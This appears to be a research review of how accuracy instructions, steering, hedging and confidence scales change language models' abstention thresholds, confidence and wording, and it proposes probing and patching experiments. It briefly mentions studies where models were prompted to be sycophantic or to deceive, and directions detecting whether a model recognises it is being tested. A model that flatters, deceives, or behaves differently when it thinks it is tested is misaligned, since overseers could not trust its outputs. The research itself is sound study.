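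Warnings sometimes improve discrimination. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the credibility of texts with and without warnings about misinformation. Most of the warnings changed the criterion more than discrimination, but a general instruction to be sceptical raised the AUROC of GPT-OSS-20B from .73 to .82, and a simple warning raised that of Gemma 2 27B from .76 to .82. These texts were a poor test of detecting falsehood, because most of the supposedly misleading ones were true or impossible to verify. In a further test with notices that were definitely false, the simple warning improved the ratings of all five models, and AUROC rose by .02 to .20 across the three kinds of warning tested.

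The improvement in the ratings only partly carried over to the models' actions. After rating a notice, each model was asked to act on it, for example by making a payment with a simulated tool. The simple warning reduced the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine ones from 89% to 48%. If acting on a genuine notice counts as a hit and acting on a false one as a false alarm, the threshold (c) rose from −0.34 to +0.76 and discrimination (d′) fell from 1.78 to 1.43. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 8B's d′ fell from 1.08 to 0.70.

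The warning therefore made the ratings more discriminating, but it only made these two models act more cautiously. An accuracy instruction could likewise improve a model's stated confidence without improving its choice of which answers to withhold.

### Moving the criterion without a prompt

Researchers can also move the criterion by changing a model's activations or weights. To measure the effect, Dong and colleagues built FlipAct, a set of yes/no questions in which a rule calculates how strongly the facts favour an action:

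evidence = distance from normal before the action − distance from normal after it

For example, a very dry room is two steps from normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it back to normal, so the evidence is +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps leaves it five steps from normal, so the evidence is −3. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

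P("Yes") = σ(a × (evidence − τ))

The slope a measures discrimination, and τ is the criterion, the amount of evidence at which the model is equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No". The curve resembles the abstention rule that Kumaran and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o, but here the evidence comes from a rule outside the model.

Steering five models towards "Yes" made all of them more likely to call a tool on When2Call. For example, Mistral Small 24B's tool-call rate rose from 37% to 55%, and its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. But the researchers only considered steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, which limited how far discrimination could change. In a wider test of 16 models, steering had a significant effect in 11, and only four of those passed both controls.

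They also trained four models to reproduce the answers of their own steered copies, a process called distillation. This kept the change after the steering had ended:

| Model | Discrimination (a), before and after | Criterion (τ), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | .47 → .55 | +2.33 → −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | .75 → .73 | +1.88 → +0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .36 → .35 | +2.17 → +0.30 |
| Mistral Small 24B | .59 → .42 | +3.47 → +0.19 |

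None of the changes in discrimination was statistically significant. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma, a further test ruled out a change of more than .12, which is strong evidence that discrimination stayed stable. The data for the other two models were too uncertain to rule out a larger change.

The shift towards acting carried over to six other benchmarks, including some on tool use. AUROC hardly changed on the five where the researchers could calculate it from the answer probabilities. Accuracy generally rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and fell where it had been too ready to act. Training on correct answers instead improved discrimination on FlipAct, but also moved the criterion, and the improvement didn't carry over consistently to the other benchmarks.

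When Dong and colleagues reversed the question by asking whether using the tool was a mistake, most of the shift on FlipAct reversed too, so the models had mainly become more inclined to say "Yes". But the shift in two distilled models was more than a preference for that word, because on two benchmarks where "Yes" wasn't an option, they still moved further towards acting than versions trained only to favour "Yes". Tests of "be accurate" face a similar problem, since the prompt may only make a model more inclined to say "I don't know".

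### Is temperature a threshold?

Sampling temperature is a poor control for caution, because raising it can make a model more likely both to abstain and to give a wrong answer. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low value concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high value spreads it out. In the earlier question about Australia's capital, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of "I", the start of "I don't know", from 9% to 19%, but it also increases that of "Sydney" from 24% to 31%.

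In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature changes the criterion without changing discrimination. Three small models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2. As the temperature rose, the criterion increased, and so did the AUROC of token confidence, by .07 to .15 over the full range. But accuracy fell, for example from 59% to 34% on trivia questions for the base version of Llama 3 8B, so the higher AUROC did not mean that the models knew more. High temperatures probably increased the number of unlikely answers, which were often wrong and easy to recognise from their low probabilities.

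A companion study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), corrected an automatic scoring method that had marked many long but correct answers as wrong. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, confidence stayed about equally informative about correctness in three of four models, while accuracy still fell. The companion study also used a different measure and a narrower range of temperatures than the other study, so the correction may not explain why their results differ. In both studies, though, temperature changed the answers themselves, which a confidence threshold would not do.

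### From yes/no judgements to withheld answers

The yes/no and tool-use experiments show that prompts often change the criterion more than discrimination. This is only indirect evidence about factual answers, because the correct response in those tasks depends only on the question. When a model decides whether to withhold an answer, the correct decision depends on whether its answer is right. An instruction that improves some answers therefore moves them from the wrong group to the right group, which can change H, F and d′ even if the model's confidence stays the same. An experimenter can avoid this by generating the answers before adding the instruction and leaving them unchanged.

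d′ can also be misleading because it assumes equally wide bell curves of confidence for right and wrong answers. Cacioli found that Mistral 7B's token confidence varied more among right answers, with the spread among wrong answers estimated at .78 times as large. At that ratio, a stricter threshold that cut F from 50% to 16% would raise d′ by .22 with no improvement in discrimination. Comparing AUROC avoids this error because it covers every possible threshold.

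The most direct test on factual questions was a small exploratory one by Cacioli. Conservative system prompts made Llama 3 8B refuse 11% of questions and Mistral 7B refuse 8%. The criterion changed by no more than .11, and discrimination fell by .11 to .25 on a scale similar to d′. This doesn't look like a change in threshold alone. But the study's criterion described how the answers' probabilities compared with fixed cut-offs, so it didn't measure the models' own decisions to withhold answers. The test also used the faulty scoring method.

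Small models do have a confidence signal that could support a threshold. In the corrected data, Cacioli withheld the half of each model's answers with the lowest token confidence. This raised accuracy on the remaining answers by 17 to 26 percentage points. For the base version of Llama 3, accuracy rose from 48% to 74%.

Zong and colleagues' study of GPT-5 mini includes the model's guesses after it abstained, so d′ and c can also be calculated for withheld factual answers.

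| Prompt | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points and a confidence rating | 90% | 52% | 1.24 | −0.67 |
| The same, with the five principles | 80% | 36% | 1.21 | −0.25 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" only | 47% | 12% | 1.10 | +0.63 |

The criterion differs greatly between the prompts, while d′ hardly changes. Many of the yes/no experiments showed the same pattern, but here the model is withholding factual answers. This result depends on the forced guesses being a fair guide to what the model would have answered.

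Even so, c only measures where the threshold lies relative to the model's confidence, so these figures can't distinguish a higher threshold from lower confidence in every answer.

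## When an instruction changes the wording but not the confidence

A model's stated confidence could help show whether "be accurate" raises its threshold for answering or lowers its confidence. But the instruction might only lead the model to add "probably" or "I think" to answers it would have given anyway.

### The same claim with different hedging

Suppose you ask a model for the capital of Australia and it replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". With "be accurate" in the prompt, it replies "I think the capital of Australia is probably Canberra". The instruction has made "I" more likely than "The" as the first word, and "probably" more likely than a city name after "is". When the model then names a city, the odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney" may be the same as before.

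To check, an experimenter could ask the model the question many times under each prompt, ignore the hedges and count how often it names each city. If 70% of the replies name Canberra under both prompts, the model's confidence in the claim probably hasn't changed. The ratio of the two cities' token probabilities should also stay the same, if the experimenter measures it where the city appears and not at the start of the reply. So should coverage and accuracy over many questions.

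The clearest case is a rewrite of a finished answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a model a response and a list of hedging words, and tells it to rewrite the response to match the tone of those words while keeping the meaning. Because the answer comes first, the new hedges can't affect which answer the model chose.

An instruction that changes only the wording still affects readers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier findings that people trust hedged text less and confident text more, even when the confident text is wrong. If a model hedged every answer equally, its users would become more cautious about right and wrong answers alike.

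### Hedges that come before the answer

When a model hedges before it answers, the hedge becomes part of the text it uses to predict the answer, so the wording can affect the answer. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested this in *Navigating the Grey Area* by adding one of 50 openings, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", to short factual questions and having the model complete the answer.

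OpenAI's GPT-3 answered less accurately after openings that expressed certainty (40% on average) than after openings that expressed uncertainty (47%). On one set of trivia questions, it was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% of the time after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Much of the gap came from verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as "realize". After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named 14% of capital cities correctly, while after many other openings it named all of them correctly.

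The uncertain openings worked without making GPT-3 surer of the right answer. When it answered correctly, it gave the right answer slightly less probability after uncertain openings than after certain ones on three of the four question sets (53% against 55% on trivia, for example). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model was imitating its training text. In posts from a group of question-and-answer websites, phrases like "I'm sure" appeared more than twice as often in questions as in answers, so they may have been a poor sign that a correct answer would follow.

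The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which got 82% of trivia questions right after hedged openings and 79% after emphatic ones. These models are old, and the effect may differ in size in current ones. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) describes a newer version of the test, which adds expressions of certainty or uncertainty to a prompt and checks whether the model keeps its original answer. It checks this separately for original answers that were right and those that were wrong.

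An experimenter who wants to isolate a change of wording can therefore ask for the answer first and any comment on its certainty afterwards.

### Do hedges follow confidence?

Hedging would be useful if models hedged mainly when they were unsure. When they aren't asked to hedge, their hedging is only weakly related to whether they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and the amount of hedging separated the two with an AUROC of .56, barely better than chance.

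Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, examined whether instructions could improve this. They compared how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. To measure consistency, they sampled 20 more responses to the same question and calculated the share that supported each claim in the original. Another language model then scored how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. These scores correlated at about .67 with people's ratings of the same hedging phrases. For each response:

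faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − consistency|

If the answer is Canberra in 70% of the samples, an unhedged "The capital is Canberra" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.7. A hedged version with a decisiveness of 0.7 would have a faithfulness of 1. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether Canberra is correct.

The researchers then averaged faithfulness so that every level of consistency counted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores .5 on this average if its consistency covers the whole range. When not instructed to express uncertainty, 16 models scored between .36 and .54, and many hardly hedged.

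Four generic instructions to express uncertainty helped by similar amounts. Even with the best prompt chosen separately for each model and set of questions, average scores only rose to between .50 and .62. These scores overstate what a user would get by picking one prompt in advance. The researchers also tried 12 more elaborate strategies, including worked examples and step-by-step instructions, on five models. The best added at most .08 to a model's average score.

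The method they propose, MetaFaith, uses one model to write a system prompt for another. The most effective of these prompts described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. To find out which part mattered, the researchers removed the description and kept the examples. The table gives the scores on PopQA for prompts written by GPT-4o:

| Model | Generic instruction | With hedging examples | With the examples and the description |
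|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .60 | .66 | .73 |
| GPT-4o mini | .57 | .69 | .75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | .51 | .60 | .63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .53 | .69 | .72 |

In three of the four models, the hedging examples alone gave at least two-thirds of the improvement, although Liu and colleagues call the description crucial. Accuracy stayed about the same under the MetaFaith prompts, so the higher scores came mainly from different wording rather than better answers.

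The scores also don't show that the models hedged in the right places. If consistency were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that made every claim sound 50% certain would score .75, because the average distance between .5 and the consistency would be .25. No score in the table is higher than .75, so moderate hedging everywhere could account for much of the improvement, although people preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the generic instruction in 83% of comparisons. The same caution applies to the scores of .5 to .7 that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives as typical of the best current models.

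### What "probably" means to a model

Models may use hedges consistently but in their own way, so that "probably" always marks the same level of confidence even if people would read it differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then scored each hedging phrase by the average consistency of the sentences in which the model used it.

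The phrase values were fairly stable within one set of questions but shifted between sets. GPT-5's values differed from the consistency of individual sentences by .11 on average when both came from the same set, and by .26 when they came from different sets. Within a set, different phrases also had similar values, although the models' consistency generally ranged from 0 to 1.

The order of the phrases was more stable than their values, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between question sets fell from .88 to .27 in Qwen3-32B. Whether this model hedges is therefore a much better guide to its confidence than whether it chooses "probably" or "I think". If "be accurate" makes a model replace one hedge with another, an experimenter can't convert the two phrases into percentages and treat the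 difference as a change in confidence.

### A direction for hedging

Researchers can also change how much a model hedges by steering its activations. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction that controls hedging in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They told the models to hedge if they were uncertain, sampled several answers to each question, and had another model score how uncertain each answer sounded. At each layer, they then took the activations at the last token of the question and calculated:

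hedging direction = average for the most hedged questions − average for the least hedged questions

They rescaled the result to length 1. Adding it to the activations made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction taken from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

To compare hedging with the model's underlying uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups:

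entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers of "Canberra" have an entropy of 0, seven of "Canberra" and three of "Sydney" have an entropy of .61, and ten different answers have the maximum, 2.30. In Llama 3.1 8B, this entropy correlated with hedging at .59 on TriviaQA, .38 on a set of real search queries and .05 on PopQA.

The correlation for PopQA is misleadingly low because Llama consistently declined 31% of those questions. Ten replies of "I don't know" sound very uncertain but have an entropy of 0, since they all mean the same thing. But Llama consistently declined only 3% of the search queries, and the correlation was weak there too, which shows that its hedging often failed to follow the variation in its answers.

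Ji and colleagues then used the direction to reduce confident errors. They steered responses that they had identified as likely to be wrong, using more force where the sampled answers varied a lot but the wording sounded sure:

steering strength = rescaled entropy − expressed uncertainty (or 0 if this is negative)

The table shows averages over the three sets of questions. The share of hedged errors is calculated from the published rates.

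| Model | Confident errors, before and after | Hedged errors after | Right answers, before and after | Refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

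Steering reduced confident errors by a fifth to more than a third, partly by adding hedges to them. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points. Hedged errors accounted for only 3.4 points of that drop, and most of the rest became refusals.

This is probably because of how the researchers built the direction. For the steering experiment, the hedged group contained questions whose answers had an uncertainty score of at least .9. In the scoring examples, an answer that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scores only .4, while a reply that avoids the question scores 1, so the hedged group must have consisted largely of questions the model declined to answer. The direction seems to mix hedging with refusal, so an instruction that moved activations along it would change how many questions the model answers as well as its wording.

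The extra refusals fell mostly on wrong answers, but this doesn't show that the model had become more selective. The experimenters chose which responses to steer, partly using entropy calculated outside the model. Simply disturbing the activations also produced part of the effect. On TriviaQA, steering Llama 3.1 8B in a random direction lowered confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, close to the 19.0% from the hedging direction. The hedging direction had a much clearer advantage on the other two datasets.

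### The scale affects the number

Asking for a number avoids the ambiguity of words like "probably", but the number depends on the scale in the prompt. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence on different scales.

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, just three numbers made up at least 78% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, which it gave to 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right.

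Models adapted poorly when the scale changed. On a scale from 60 to 100, 90 is only three-quarters of the way up, so confidence that is 90% of the way to certain should be rated 96. But the models' ratings stayed clustered near the top. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of ratings fell well outside the permitted range.

The scale also seemed to affect how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang measured this with meta-d′, a version of d′ for confidence ratings. For GPT-5.2, it was 1.84 on the usual scale, 1.92 on a 0–20 scale and 1.38 on a 60–100 scale. Accuracy on the questions stayed about the same when the researchers made the scale coarser or finer, so the format had changed the ratings but not the quality of the answers.

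The size of these differences is uncertain because Dai and Wang counted a rating as high if it was more than 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. A rating of 95 is above the lower cut-off on a 0–100 scale but below both cut-offs on a 60–100 scale. Some of the apparent loss of discrimination may therefore come from the cut-offs.

A test of "be accurate" should at least use the same confidence scale with and without the instruction. Even then, models tend to reuse a few numbers, so one that gives 95 both times may still have become somewhat less confident. This tendency might partly explain why stated confidence hardly changed when Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for errors. Sampling repeated answers can reveal smaller changes.

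### Less specific answers

Answering "in the 1990s" instead of "in 1994" changes the claim, while "probably in 1994" hedges the same claim. If the event happened in 1996, "probably in 1994" is wrong, but "in the 1990s" is still correct.

A model can therefore meet a higher threshold without abstaining. Suppose it gives a probability of .5 to 1994, .35 to the other years of the 1990s, .1 to the 1980s and .05 to earlier years. The last column measures how much each answer narrows down the date if all 100 years of the century were equally likely at first:

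| Answer | Chance of being right | Information |
|---|---|---|
| In 1994 | .50 | log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits |
| In the 1990s | .85 | log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits |
| In the 1980s or 1990s | .95 | log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits |

If the model always gives the most specific answer above its threshold, it answers "in 1994" with a threshold of .4, "in the 1990s" with .75 and "in the 1980s or 1990s" with .9. Coverage stays at 100%, so an experimenter who counted only abstentions would miss the change. If only the exact year counts as right, the more cautious answers look like errors, and if any true answer counts, the model appears to have learned something. Asking for the exact year afterwards would show that the model's confidence hasn't changed, because it would still give 1994 with a confidence of .5.

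In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme built a system that deliberately makes claims less specific so that they are more likely to be correct. It samples 100 answers from Llama 3 8B and groups those with the same meaning. It then starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones to form progressively larger sets, and GPT-4o writes a claim that covers each set. The system uses held-out questions to determine how large the set must be to reach a chosen level of accuracy. In one example, the model wrongly said that the singer Pepi Litman was born in Kyiv. Broadening the answer to central or eastern Ukraine still left it wrong, but broadening it to Ukraine made it correct.

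The small model exceeded GPT-4o's 38% accuracy on SimpleQA by answering less specifically. Any relevant answer consistent with the correct one counted as right, and the answers became steadily less informative as accuracy rose. The system also did much better than abstention on these questions. But in that comparison, a claim covering, say, 40% of the sampled answers counted the same as withholding 40% of the answers, and a user might not consider those losses equal.

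Prompting alone gave much less control. Jiang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B, with no further training, to make claims less specific until it reached a named level of confidence in them, from a guess to certainty. It did not follow these levels consistently. Versions trained on the system's rewrites did better.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters to choose how specific their answers should be. On three new sets of questions, all four gave more general answers more often when the original model's confidence had been low. In several tests on questions like those used in training, this balanced accuracy and detail better than making every answer equally general. An experimenter could test whether "be accurate" has the same effect. If it made answers more general mainly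 when the model was unsure of the exact answer, that would suggest a higher confidence threshold, while a similar shift across all answers would suggest only a change of style.

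## Tracing an instruction through the network

Some of the five possible effects of "be accurate" lead to the same answers and abstentions, so comparing replies isn't always enough to tell them apart. An experimenter with access to a model's activations can also trace the instruction from its tokens to the reply.

### Before or after the question

The words "be accurate" can affect later tokens only through attention, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, point out for prompts in general. In each attention head, the vector at the current position t produces a query q_t. Every position s up to and including t supplies a key k_s and a value v_s. The head then calculates:

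weight on s = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_{r ≤ t} exp(q_t · k_r / √d)

output at t = Σ_{s ≤ t} (weight on s) × v_s

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A token gets a large weight when its key matches the query, and the sums stop at t because a token can't attend to later tokens.

An instruction that comes before a question can therefore affect how the network processes every word of the question. An instruction that comes after the question cannot change the activations at the question's tokens, only how the network uses them at later tokens. Models that reason in writing are a partial exception, because they may restate the question after the instruction, and the instruction can then affect how the network processes the restated words.

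Attention weights add up to 1, so any attention that goes to an extra sentence leaves less for the rest of the prompt. Even an irrelevant sentence can therefore change later activations. Changes also travel a long way in untrained networks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) strongly disturbed the activations of one sentence in a list of nine. In networks with random weights, a probe on a token just after the list identified the disturbed sentence 31.5% of the time. After another 256 tokens, it still did so 21.5% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. A difference in activations after "be accurate" would therefore be unsurprising, and wouldn't by itself show that the model follows the instruction.

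### Reading the question or producing the reply

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, had Llama, OLMo and Qwen models make yes/no judgements about short texts, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or a scenario plausible. The researchers put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples. They trained probes to predict the correct judgement, either from the tokens of the text or from the tokens of the reply.

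Changing the prompt shifted the accuracy of the probes on the text by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction, and that of the probes on the reply by up to 2.2 points. The models' own accuracy tended to rise with the amount of information in the reply's tokens (a rank correlation of .62), but not with the amount in the text's tokens (−.15).

Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention to the instruction. The models' accuracy fell by 58 points when they blocked it for all later tokens, and by 4 points when they blocked it only for the text's tokens.

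The 58-point fall is less informative than it looks. The models had been right about 66% of the time, so the fall leaves about 8%, far below the 50% expected from random yes/no answers. They must mostly have stopped answering "yes" or "no", which is unsurprising because only the instruction specified those answers. The 4-point fall is better evidence, since it shows that the models could do nearly as well when they processed the text without the instruction and used the instruction only for the reply.

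If "be accurate" works the same way, it mainly affects how a model turns what it has already computed into a reply. A confidence threshold, a general reluctance to answer or a habit of hedging could act at that stage. But the instructions in this study defined the task, whereas "be accurate" modifies a task the model already has. The probes also predicted the correct judgement, not the model's confidence in its own judgement.

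### An instruction as a vector

Heyman and Vandeputte describe a prompt's effect as a difference in activations. They take a reply that a model wrote with an instruction, run it through the model with and without that instruction, and subtract one set of activations from the other at each token. For a prompt that encouraged sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was large at some tokens of the reply and close to zero at others. Steering methods that add the same vector at every token therefore don't reproduce what a prompt does.

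Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, averaged such differences over many requests to obtain a single vector for each instruction:

v = average of (activation with the instruction − activation without it)

Most of the evidence concerns instructions about format, such as writing in lower case or in German. The activations came from the last token of the prompt in four models with up to 9 billion parameters. Multiplying an instruction's vector by the matrix that turns activations into logits showed which tokens the vector promoted. The vector for lower case promoted the token "lower", and the one for German promoted common German words.

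Without an instruction, the models met the format requirements about 10% of the time by accident. Adding the vector, a single direction at one layer, raised this to about 30%, while a written instruction raised it to between 60% and 90%. The vector thus reproduced only part of the instruction's effect.

The vocabulary check would be an easy first test of "be accurate". A vector that mainly promoted "probably" and "perhaps" would suggest a change of wording, while one that promoted the first words of "I don't know" would suggest more abstention. But the vector might capture little of the instruction's effect. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) suggests that models spread a task across more attention heads when an instruction describes it than when examples demonstrate it, so there may be no single head or layer that represents "be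 accurate".

### Told to think about aquariums

An instruction can change a model's activations without changing the text it writes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or while not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely the activations during copying matched a vector for that word.

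All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. The word appeared in both prompts, so its presence can't explain the gap. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. Sentences that only mentioned the idea, such as "I often think about aquariums" and its negation, produced a much smaller gap or none. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to its baseline by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the output.

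*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) repeated the test on 25 open-weight models and also asked them to think about the word with different intensities. Prompts that specified an intensity from 1 to 4 "out of 4" produced the right order in most models, while the word "intensely" worked less consistently. The effect was strongest in the later half of the network and at tokens with little content, such as punctuation and "the". No model could follow a prompt to think about the word only at a particular layer.

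These experiments make it plausible that "be accurate" could alter an internal signal as well as the wording of a reply, but they don't show that it alters confidence. After reading "be accurate", a model may represent the concept of accuracy more strongly yet be just as sure of its answers. A model that can adjust how strongly it represents a named concept to match a given number may still fail to use a number as a confidence threshold, as many models did in the prompting experiments.

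### A partial test with "always be truthful"

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to part of the one needed to test "be accurate". They had models judge factual statements as true or false under three prompts. One told the model to be honest and always truthful, one told it to deceive, and one gave neither instruction.

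The truthful prompt changed little in most models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 74.9% to 75.9% on one set of varied claims and from 76.3% to 77.0% on another. But Gemma 2 2B became less accurate on all seven kinds of statement, and its accuracy on statements joined by "and" fell from 78% to 61%.

The researchers also compared the models' internal features under the three prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features under the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15. The features under the truthful and neutral prompts differed much less, though consistently, as would be expected if the model already tries to judge statements correctly without being told to.

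However, the prompts required an answer of "True" or "False", so the answers couldn't show whether the model was using a higher confidence threshold. Long and colleagues trained their probes to predict which word the model would say, not its confidence in that answer.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with confidence calculated from the logits. Cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the logits. An instruction to make the reported confidence match the model's own probabilities did not significantly change the average confidence or the link. The tone of a prompt can therefore shift a model's stated confidence without a matching shift in its token probabilities, so a test of "be accurate" has to measure more than stated confidence.

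### The same questions under four prompts

A fuller experiment could start with 1,000 short factual questions and an open-weight model that abstains on a moderate share of them, since a model that already answers everything, or almost nothing, leaves little room for change.

The model would first answer every question with no option to abstain. The experimenter would then show it each question with the answer it gave, and ask whether to give or withhold that answer. Fixing the answers stops the instruction from improving them. It also avoids a problem Moon encountered, where comparisons between a model's decisions and its confidence depended on how the analysis treated answers that differed between prompts.

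Every prompt would offer abstention in identical words, since in Moon's study the wording of that offer mattered far more than the stated threshold. The prompts would differ in one sentence:

- no extra sentence
- "Be accurate."
- a neutral sentence with the same number of tokens, such as "Be seated."
- "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure", with further versions at 50% and 90%

The neutral sentence serves as a control, because almost any added text can disturb a probe. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) put relevant, irrelevant and random prompts in front of texts and trained probes on the resulting activations. Strings of random words (one began "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale") sometimes improved the probes, and relevant prompts sometimes made them worse. The study used small, old models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2), but the control is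 easy to include. A second control could mention accuracy without asking for it, like the sentences Lindsey used to test whether a mention alone was enough.

The numerical prompts differ only in the number. If the model withholds more answers at 90% than at 50%, and mainly the less certain ones, the difference in its activations between the two prompts shows how the model represents a stricter threshold. This comparison doesn't work for a model that ignores the number.

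The experimenter would also vary the position of the extra sentence. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence information collects at the newline just after the answer. "Be accurate" can change what the network stores there if it comes before the question, but not if it comes after that newline. Suppose the instruction raises abstention by 20 percentage points when placed before the question and by 19 when placed after the newline (invented numbers). A drop in the stored confidence can't explain the 19-point rise, although the model might still discount that confidence when it decides whether to abstain.

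In a second version of the experiment, the model would write its own answers under each prompt. Only this version can show whether the instruction improves the answers or adds hedges to them.

### Comparing confidence probes

The obvious next step is to train a probe to predict whether each answer is right, then compare its predictions with and without the instruction. Researchers can do this in two ways, and either can give misleading results.

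If the experimenter trains a new probe for each prompt, the results won't show a general drop in confidence. The answers are fixed, so the same share of them, say 62%, is right under every prompt. A well-fitted probe will therefore predict about 62% on average for every prompt, even if the model's confidence has dropped.

The alternative is to train a probe on the neutral run and apply it to the "be accurate" run. Such a probe calculates

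predicted confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, and w and b are the probe's fitted weights. Suppose the instruction adds the same vector δ to every h, and w · δ is −0.85. An answer that had a predicted confidence of .70 now gets .50. The drop may reflect real doubt, or δ may just be a trace of the word "accurate" that happens to overlap with w.

A direction can depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël built each direction by taking activations under prompts that announced a test and subtracting activations under prompts that resembled ordinary use. Crossing six wordings of each kind gave 36 pairs, all used with the same tasks. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had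 a cosine similarity of .9995, compared with .37 for directions from different pairs.

Changing the wording could even reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between size and the measured score was +.94 with one pair of wordings and −.82 with another. Adding wordings would have made the comparison between models much more reliable, but adding test items would hardly have helped.

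A confidence probe may carry over better than Noël's directions did, because it compares sure and unsure answers under one prompt. But a vector for "be accurate" is a difference between two prompts, the kind of direction that Noël found to be unstable. The experiment therefore needs many wordings of both the instruction and the neutral sentence. The experimenter should train the confidence probe on activations from many neutral prompts, so that incidental wording affects it less, and then test it on neutral prompts not used in training. If its average prediction stays steady on those prompts but falls under most versions of "be accurate", lower confidence becomes a more credible explanation.

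### Moving the instruction between runs

Patching can show where the instruction has its effect. Because "Be accurate." and the neutral sentence have the same number of tokens, the experimenter can run the neutral prompt and replace the activations at the neutral sentence with those from "Be accurate."

Replacing them at every layer, for all later tokens, would recreate the "be accurate" run. Limiting which later tokens can read the replacement is more informative. In another invented example, the instruction raises abstention by 20 percentage points. If the replacement raises it by 3 points when only the question's tokens can read the replacement, and by 16 when only the tokens after the answer can, the instruction acts mainly on the decision. Waldis and colleagues' results make that outcome likely, but their tasks had no option to abstain.

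Researchers can also strengthen attention to an instruction instead of blocking it. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, a 2026 paper, describes an earlier method called SpotLight, which improves instruction following by keeping a chosen share of attention on the instruction's tokens. If abstention rose steadily with attention to "be accurate" but not with attention to the neutral sentence, that would be good evidence that the instruction's content matters.

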